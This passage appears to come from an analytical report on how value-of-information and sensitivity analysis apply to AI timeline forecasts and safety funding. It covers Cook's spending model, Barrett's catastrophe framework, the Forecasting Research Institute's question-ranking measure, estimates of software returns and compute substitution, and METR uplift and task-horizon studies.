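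The result also depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. In 2022 their medians were five and 17 years away. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts were much closer, at about five and nine years away. In Cook's model, reducing p from 50 to 25 per cent moves the median arrival of AGI from 2030 to 2033. By the squared rule, re-planning after that change gains only about 1.4 per cent. A funder who re-planned after every revision of this size would gain little, at least if the model's other inputs were still right.

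The largest gains from knowing the timeline were about as large as those Cook thought the AI safety community could get by switching from its actual spending to the best schedule. He believed the community was spending much too little even for medium timelines. If so, a funder in 2022 could have improved its plan by spending more, without first learning which forecast was right.

### Barrett's framework for catastrophic risks

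Published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids having to choose one by ranking safety measures by how much they reduce the annual probability of catastrophe per dollar. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk.)

In this framework, the value of information is the most that research could cost before it cancelled out the benefit of choosing a better measure:

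value = E[c_b × (r_a / r_b) − c_a]

Here c_b and r_b are the cost and risk reduction of the measure chosen before the research, and c_a and r_a are those of the measure chosen afterwards. Suppose a $10 billion measure would cut the risk by one unit, and research reveals another $10 billion measure that would cut it by 1.5 units. The decision-maker could pay up to $5 billion for the research and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as before.

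Barrett's example compares two measures: a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids, and a $1.8 trillion stockpile that could feed everyone for a year. He simulated the uncertain risks and benefits 10,000 times, with and without nuclear war:

| Risks included | Best measure on average | Chance that the other is better | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Asteroid programme | 0.1% | $400 million |
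| Asteroids, comets and nuclear war | Food stockpile | 20% | $2 billion |

The $400 million figure is sensitive to a small number of simulations. A 0.1 per cent chance corresponds to about ten of the 10,000 simulations. If the value comes only from changed choices, those ten average $400 billion each, and a few more or fewer would change the figure substantially.

Barrett lists AI among the global risks but doesn't model it. Modeling it would require knowing what each AI policy costs and how much it reduces the risk. The formula also assumes that annual probabilities stay constant, which suits asteroids much better than a technology whose danger depends on when it arrives. In the example, including nuclear war changed which measure was best, so a value-of-information study that looks only at AI could mislead a funder who might also spend the money on other risks.

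### Ranking questions by how much they change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, has a measure that needs no options or payoffs. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used it to look for early signs of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They call the measure "value of information", but it is the amount by which the answer to one question is expected to change a forecaster's probability for another:

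VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U))

U is extinction caused by AI, and c is the event in the question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Dividing the VOI by its maximum, −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p) with p = P(U), gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. This share can be compared between people who start from very different probabilities.

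One forecaster in the study put the probability of extinction at 0.1 per cent. The same forecaster gave a 0.5 per cent chance that AI systems would cut many people off from their money, voting or the internet by 2030, and would raise the probability of extinction to 10 per cent if that happened. For these estimates to be consistent, the probability of extinction would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent if it didn't happen. The VOI is then 0.00198 out of a possible 0.00791, so learning whether this happens would remove 25 per cent of the uncertainty on average.

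To generate the questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) about events that would change their minds. The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk gave each one about a minute's thought. Thirteen questions went on to a longer survey, in which the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each and 11 experts answered random subsets. A later survey of superforecasters added more questions. The table shows the average share of uncertainty that each answer would remove:

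| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or the internet by 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
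| AI investment is high and safety indicators are poor by 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters' top questions concern actual harm, and the experts' top questions concern whether AI can be made safe. With so few people, however, the order of the questions isn't reliable. One superforecaster's answer of 25 per cent accounts for most of the group's 3.6 per cent average on the second question, and the other seven averaged about 0.5 per cent. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

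There is better evidence that the interviews helped. Among questions about events by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites, a significant difference. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the new questions to public forecasts.

On average, questions about 2050 to 2070 reduced the experts' uncertainty by 5.9 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for questions about 2030. That limits the practical use of the experts' top questions, because a funder choosing a schedule today can't wait until 2070 for an answer.

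McCaslin and colleagues also measured how much a question is expected to reduce disagreement. Their "value of discrimination" is the current distance between two people's probabilities minus the distance they expect once the answer is known. A question that is informative for both people still scores zero if it would move them in the same direction without changing the distance between them. It scores below zero if they expect to disagree more afterwards. The eight superforecasters had already spent a long time on disagreements about AI risk in the study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which brought together 22 people with opposing views.

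### A changed forecast and a better decision

The institute's measure is the expected improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. It therefore ranks questions by their value to someone who only wants a good score, just as first-order Sobol indices rank inputs by their value to someone who wants to reduce squared error. The results can differ greatly even between these two aims. For one forecaster, the answer that removed 25 per cent of the uncertainty would reduce the variance by only 5 per cent.

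The same answer may have no value to someone making a decision. The experts' average probability of extinction was about 17 per cent. They gave the event in the second question a 37 per cent chance, and if it happened, their estimate would rise by a factor of 1.9, to about 32 per cent. If it didn't happen, their estimate would have to fall to about 8 per cent. Suppose a policy is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 5 per cent. The experts would support it before learning the answer and after either answer, so the answer doesn't help them decide.

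McCaslin and colleagues present question-writing as the first stage of a longer process, in which forecasters later estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk. Those estimates would supply some of the payoffs that a true value-of-information calculation needs.

### Disputed payoffs

Even when a study does include payoffs, people may disagree about them. Apart from discounting, Cook counts success as equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that the date matters, because preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. Two contributors, Mia and Will, separately estimated the value of the future without a takeover, where 1 is the best outcome they considered:

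| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is a product of four probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding an outcome where fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.) Both contributors think extreme concentration of power is more likely if automation comes in 2027 than in 2035, because progress would be faster and institutions less prepared. They rate 2045 lower than 2035 mainly because they think China would have more influence by then.

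Avoiding a takeover is worth 29 per cent more in 2035 than in 2027 by Mia's figures, and 54 per cent more by Will's. Forethought gives the numbers little weight and concedes that the same exercise on another day could have ranked the shortest timeline first.

A dispute of this size can change a spending decision. In Cook's table, a funder limited to the two schedules should choose the one for short timelines if the probability of short timelines is above 56 per cent. That threshold rises to 62 per cent if success on medium timelines is worth 29 per cent more, and to 66 per cent if it is worth 54 per cent more. A funder at 60 per cent would therefore switch to the medium-timelines schedule after accepting either estimate, even with no new evidence about timelines. These thresholds are only illustrative, because the two sets of scenarios don't match exactly.

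Payoffs also depend on what the decision-maker can offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on dates nearer 2035, because spending tens of billions of dollars well takes time. If so, Cook's figure of a 20 per cent gain from switching to a faster schedule is probably too high for a very large funder. Forethought tentatively favours focusing on the longest timelines for work that would improve the future if there is no takeover, because it expects a takeover to be less likely on those timelines.

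### Does timelines research change enough decisions?

A sceptic could use these studies to argue that research on timelines rarely matters. Small revisions to a forecast barely change the best schedule, and a funder who spends too little under every plausible timeline should spend more whatever the research finds. Forethought agrees that many strategies help across a range of AGI dates. For example, safety work aimed at short timelines also trains people who can work on other problems if AGI comes later.

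Some choices do depend on the date, though. Forethought's examples include outreach to school and university students, support for early-career politicians, and building up AI safety research in China. These projects take years to produce results, so they are much less valuable if AI research is fully automated by 2027. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable in that case. Postponing the slow projects until the date is clearer also risks finishing them too late, because some need to start now to be ready in time.

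Another reply is that the stakes are high. *Improving judgments of existential risk* claims that even modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, would save a massive number of lives in expectation. High stakes multiply the value of a better decision, but they don't give value to information that leaves the decision unchanged. Cook's model supports a more limited version of the argument. For an undecided funder, perfect knowledge of which forecast is right would raise the discounted chance of success by about one percentage point, which could justify a lot of research. A study that moves the funder's credence by only 10 percentage points would raise that chance by 0.04 points.

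The time spent on research has a cost as well. Cook offers a rough model, which he calls highly flawed, of someone who stops work for T years to think about timelines when AGI is N years away. If they change their mind, the break-even point is

(N − T) × new output per year = N × old output per year

Suppose the thinking always reveals which forecast is right, and N is five years for short timelines and 17 for medium ones. If the utilities from the capacity model are treated as yearly output, someone who is 90 per cent confident in short timelines could spend about ten months on the question before the lost time outweighed the expected benefit. For someone 90 per cent confident in medium timelines, the limit is less than three weeks. The first person has more to gain because, if they are wrong, they have 17 years to benefit from a better plan.

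## Whether sensitivity results changed what was researched

The best evidence that a sensitivity result influenced research is a document in which the researchers cite it as their reason for doing the work. A study's appearance after a sensitivity analysis ranked its subject near the top is weak evidence, because the researchers may have had other reasons or never seen the ranking. A result can't have prompted work that began before it was produced.

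By this test, the move from task horizons to coding uplift is the clearest case of sensitivity results changing what was researched. The evidence is more mixed for research on the returns to software and for METR's longer tasks.

### The returns to software research

Davidson's 2023 ranking of parameters by their effect on takeoff speed put the returns to software research fourth. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared methods of estimating such returns and applied them to several kinds of software. They wrote that they wanted the software estimates "for reasons independent of this work".

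Epoch AI, where all three worked, explained in a companion post that the estimates were of interest because they could show whether the returns parameter r is above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining software progress. The post uses Davidson's term for such progress, a "software singularity". Epoch AI had programmed Davidson's model, so its staff presumably knew his ranking, but they gave this switching value as their reason.

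The threshold explains why they estimated r, but the choice of software depended heavily on the available data. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has public records of its improvements and of the tests its developers run, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 data points. For each of the other four kinds of software they had only one, an average rate of progress over a period of four to 21 years. They estimated r both by a quick method, dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, and by a fuller statistical model:

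| Kind of software | Quick estimate of r | Fuller estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 |

For chess, the two methods put r on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. Of the other four, only the solvers have a 90% interval for r that excludes 1. The study therefore narrowed the range for r without settling whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

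Davidson ranked the parallelisation penalty, λ, above the returns to software, r, but λ is harder to measure. When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, researchers can estimate only the ratio λ/β, which equals r. In figures for the whole US economy, the two series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are about as useful for estimating λ and β separately as three uncorrelated observations. Chess was an exception, with λ estimated at 0.39. So even if researchers had followed Davidson's ranking exactly, they would have made more progress on r than on λ.

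### Can labour replace compute?

Epoch AI warned in its post that r would overstate the case for a software singularity if research also needs experiments that better software doesn't make much cheaper. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute.

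Their reason for estimating σ comes from their own model. If the supply of compute is fixed, software progress accelerates without limit only under these conditions:

| Value of σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's weight in research is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative |

A negative β means that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. An explosion is therefore plausible if σ is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1, which is why they call σ crucial. This passes the test, although the result is algebra from the same paper, not a previously published ranking.

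Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers. They first measured research compute in operations and estimated σ at 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had bought far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace people. They then measured research compute by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the largest training runs. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

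In the earlier example, where AI increases labour a hundredfold while compute stays the same, research effort rises about 35-fold with the σ estimate of 2.58 and not at all with the estimate of zero.

The data can't show which estimate is closer. Whitfill and Wu had only one report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments is therefore an assumption, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

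Critics also wanted this number. One reader of Davidson's work on software-driven explosions asked him to pin down both r and the degree of substitution, because together they could determine whether an explosion sustains itself. Online debate may therefore explain Whitfill and Wu's study as well as any formal analysis does, and they cite that debate, including Davidson's summary of it.

More recent papers have extended the theory more than the measurements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds separate bottlenecks for human labour, data, and the compute used to run experiments, train AI and operate it. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu but leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes getting better data by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing their progress.

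### From horizons to uplift

When the AI Futures Model came out in December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate than the task horizon, if the data existed. He wanted a good study every six months over several years so that he could project when AI would make every engineer ten times as productive. He was nervous about horizons because he didn't know whether their growth would accelerate, or whether an automated coder needed a horizon of one month or 100 years. These are two of the leading inputs in the developers' own sensitivity analysis, but he didn't cite it as his reason.

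Kwa cited a sensitivity result as his reason for building a model without task horizons, which took him about 15 hours. In METR's February 2026 note, he objected that changing the doubling difficulty growth factor could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspected that the task horizon was too poorly defined to settle the factor's value, and that even rough estimates of uplift would give much tighter confidence intervals.

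Kwa also listed the data he wanted. To find out how much AI research is already automated, he suggested randomised trials, surveys of AI companies' staff and records of coding agents at work. To find out how quickly automation spreads, he suggested repeating the uplift studies and counting the tasks that AI takes over each year.

This list only partly follows his own sensitivity analysis. It includes no measure of the diminishing returns to software research, one of the two most influential inputs, and it puts the current share of automated work first, though that input had only a modest effect. One good reason to measure that share is that two measurements a year apart also show how fast automation is spreading.

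Lifland doubted that uplift would give much tighter intervals. After talking, he and Kwa agreed that it could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026, though perhaps not on how likely that was. Kwa then tried to show that even guesses about uplift count against very late dates. In his model,

automated share = 1 − 1/uplift

The AI Futures Model's website gave an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which implies that 37.5 per cent of the work was automated. Kwa assumed that the share was at most 20 per cent a year earlier. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds, log(f/(1 − f)), rises steadily with progress. An increase from 20 to 37.5 per cent raises it from −1.39 to −0.51, and at that yearly pace the share would reach 95 per cent about four years later. Kwa calculated that AI would then have a task horizon of 14 years, far less than Lifland's requirement of 125. Kwa concluded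 that automation should come before about 2045 even if horizon growth doesn't accelerate.

Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift, its trend, or whether automation follows a logistic curve. He found it easier to believe that uplift could give similar or slightly better intervals than that it could give much tighter ones. Kwa agreed that they needed better data.

The website's figure was also out of date, and should have been 1.8. With that correction, the same calculation reaches 95 per cent in 2.7 years instead of four. This supports Lifland's doubt about precision, since a small change in one guess shortens the wait by a third. It doesn't weaken Kwa's case against dates in the late 2040s, because the correction moves the forecast date of automation earlier.

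"Uplift" can mean either a gain equivalent to having more engineers or a gain in speed, which adds to the difficulty. The 1.8 means that AI helps as much as having 1.8 times as many engineers. In the AI Futures Model, that many engineers would speed up the work by a factor of only √1.8, or about 1.34, because people working in parallel get in each other's way.

### The August 2026 update

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives to the task horizon. The developers gave two reasons: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, and people disagree about how much horizon growth will accelerate, which can lead to "vastly different predictions". The effect of that disagreement on predictions is a sensitivity result, so the update is a case of a sensitivity result changing what was researched.

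The sensitivity to acceleration probably strengthened an existing plan. After the model's launch, one developer had said that the team wanted several ways of setting the compute requirement, to make the model more robust, but ran out of time.

The uplift method uses the present uplift and its growth rate to calculate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's revenue grows exponentially with its systems' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. The developers then guess what revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder.

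They gave uplift the most weight because they are less uncertain about what level of uplift corresponds to an automated coder. They also expect uplift to accelerate, but acceleration affects the date much less for uplift than for horizons. They see easier measurement as the main advantage of horizons.

That disadvantage of uplift is serious. The developers' best evidence about its growth comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The developers lengthen the doubling time to 3.5 months because the later survey covered Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. But the 1.25 is a median from people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean, so part of the rise could be due to changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the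 answers.

Kokotajlo used five months per doubling, partly out of deference to other researchers' impressions. At 3.5 months, his 21-month wait for the automated coder would fall to 15 months. The method has made one poorly known input, the acceleration of horizons, less important, but it depends on others that nobody has measured well. The forecasts became only slightly earlier, and the developers felt somewhat more confident in them.

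### METR's uplift experiments

METR had begun collecting uplift data before Kokotajlo or Kwa asked for it. In a trial it published in July 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. This gap between belief and result is a good reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's as a measure of uplift.

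A developer who takes 19 per cent longer works at 0.84 times the normal speed, so uplift minus one is −0.16. The August update's simple uplift model can't be started from that result. It applies only once AI has begun to help, because uplift minus one follows an exponential trend, which can't go from negative to positive.

A later METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, according to the AI Futures Project. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. Even if the true value is in this range, uplift minus one could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.2. That fivefold difference is 2.3 doublings, or about a year at Kokotajlo's pace.

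Forecasters also need to know how uplift is changing, and the selection problem may get worse over time. As AI becomes more useful, fewer developers will agree to work without it, and those who do will probably be the ones it helps least. Later studies would then underestimate uplift by more than earlier ones did, so uplift would seem to grow more slowly than it really does.

The 2025 trial can't have been a response to Kwa's argument or the August update. METR's work probably had some influence on them instead, by making uplift a more practical basis for a model. Kwa, who works at METR, hoped in February that better evidence would arrive by the middle or third quarter of 2026.

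### Longer tasks

METR added more long tasks when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. Its analysis showing that the choice of tasks was the largest source of uncertainty in recent horizons came two months later, so that result can't have prompted the change. It could have influenced the even longer tasks METR has added since, but METR had a simpler reason to add those. Leading systems were solving some of its hardest tasks, so it would have needed harder ones even if nobody used its results to forecast dates.

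In a discussion of the first-quarter update, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters hoped that people would test AI on longer coding tasks that take humans weeks, months or years. Clear evidence of accelerating time horizons would move the forecast much earlier.

The toy model shows how long the tasks would have to be to tell an accelerating trend from a steady one. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours, the next doubling takes five months, and each later doubling takes either the same time or 10 per cent less than the one before. After three doublings, at 96 hours, the accelerating trend is only about six weeks ahead, which is too little to notice given the uncertainty about the doubling time. After six doublings it is more than six months ahead, but METR would then need tasks that take a person about 770 hours, or four and a half working months.

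Such tasks may be too expensive. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that the cost of building tasks and timing people on them rises exponentially with the tasks' length, and that METR might practically give up measuring horizons by 2027. If so, METR's budget will limit what it can learn about acceleration, however important that input is.

It is easier to show that METR's measurements changed the forecasts. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, and its reasons included the switch to METR's new suite and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

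### What researchers chose not to study

Expected sensitivity can also be a reason to leave something out of a model. One reader asked why the AI Futures Model didn't assume that companies divide their compute optimally between experiments, running AI and other uses. A developer replied that the team would have liked more time for this, but gave it low priority because they expected it to affect the results less than other things.

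The developer had not tested this expectation, but suggested an easy check, which was to see whether moving a chip from automated coding to experiments would change the pace of progress in the model. If companies were dividing their compute optimally, a small move would make no difference. The developer bet that it would make one. That would show that the division wasn't optimal, but not how far a better one would shift the dates.

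Another reason for leaving out compute allocation was that the developer wasn't sure what "optimal" should mean. For example, if a company wants the most capable system by December, its optimal schedule is to spend all its compute on experiments until a certain day and then switch all of it to training, which is unnatural. Because the model leaves out compute allocation, a later sensitivity analysis can't rank it, so a mistaken guess about its importance could go unnoticed.

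In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader asked when advanced AI would cure all diseases or reverse ageing. The developers replied that they had made some predictions but had worked on them much less because they are "less decision-relevant". This is the reasoning behind value-of-information analysis, applied without a calculation.

### Inputs that matter in only one model

A sensitivity ranking can direct research towards an input that matters only because of how one model works. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is decisive for Whitfill and Wu, but Kwa set it to exactly 1. He argued that another value would hardly change his dates, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period in his model. Lifland pointed out that the ratio isn't limited in this way in the AI Futures Model, where AI eventually does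 all the coding, but he accepted the simplification for Kwa's model.

How much σ matters also depends on what Whitfill and Wu's model assumes about how better software affects the cost of experiments. A reader suggested that better software might make both experiments and AI researchers cheaper to run. Labour and experiments would then grow together, so neither would hold the other back, and progress would accelerate whenever λ is larger than β, whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu agreed, but only for the version of the model that measures compute in operations. In the other version, better software also makes the largest training runs more powerful, so companies can't run any more experiments at that scale than before. It may therefore be worth finding out how software progress affects the cost of experiments before spending much on a better estimate of σ.

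The doubling difficulty growth factor similarly became much less important when the AI Futures Project gave most weight to uplift. Better evidence about the factor would still help people who forecast from horizons, but it would now change the project's own dates less.

The growth of AI's research taste is a safer choice for that project, because it affects takeoff whichever method sets the date of the automated coder. P-Zero Research, a new organisation, is preparing an evaluation of research taste. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with verifiable answers in preliminary results. P-Zero is measuring the input that ranked first for takeoff speed, but that alone doesn't show that it chose the input because of the ranking.

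This evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast research taste improves. A reader of the August update noticed that his and Kokotajlo's forecasts for AI that matches top experts still weren't converging, and asked which milestones would resolve the difference. The replies discussed how to measure the gap and called it concerning, but didn't name a milestone.
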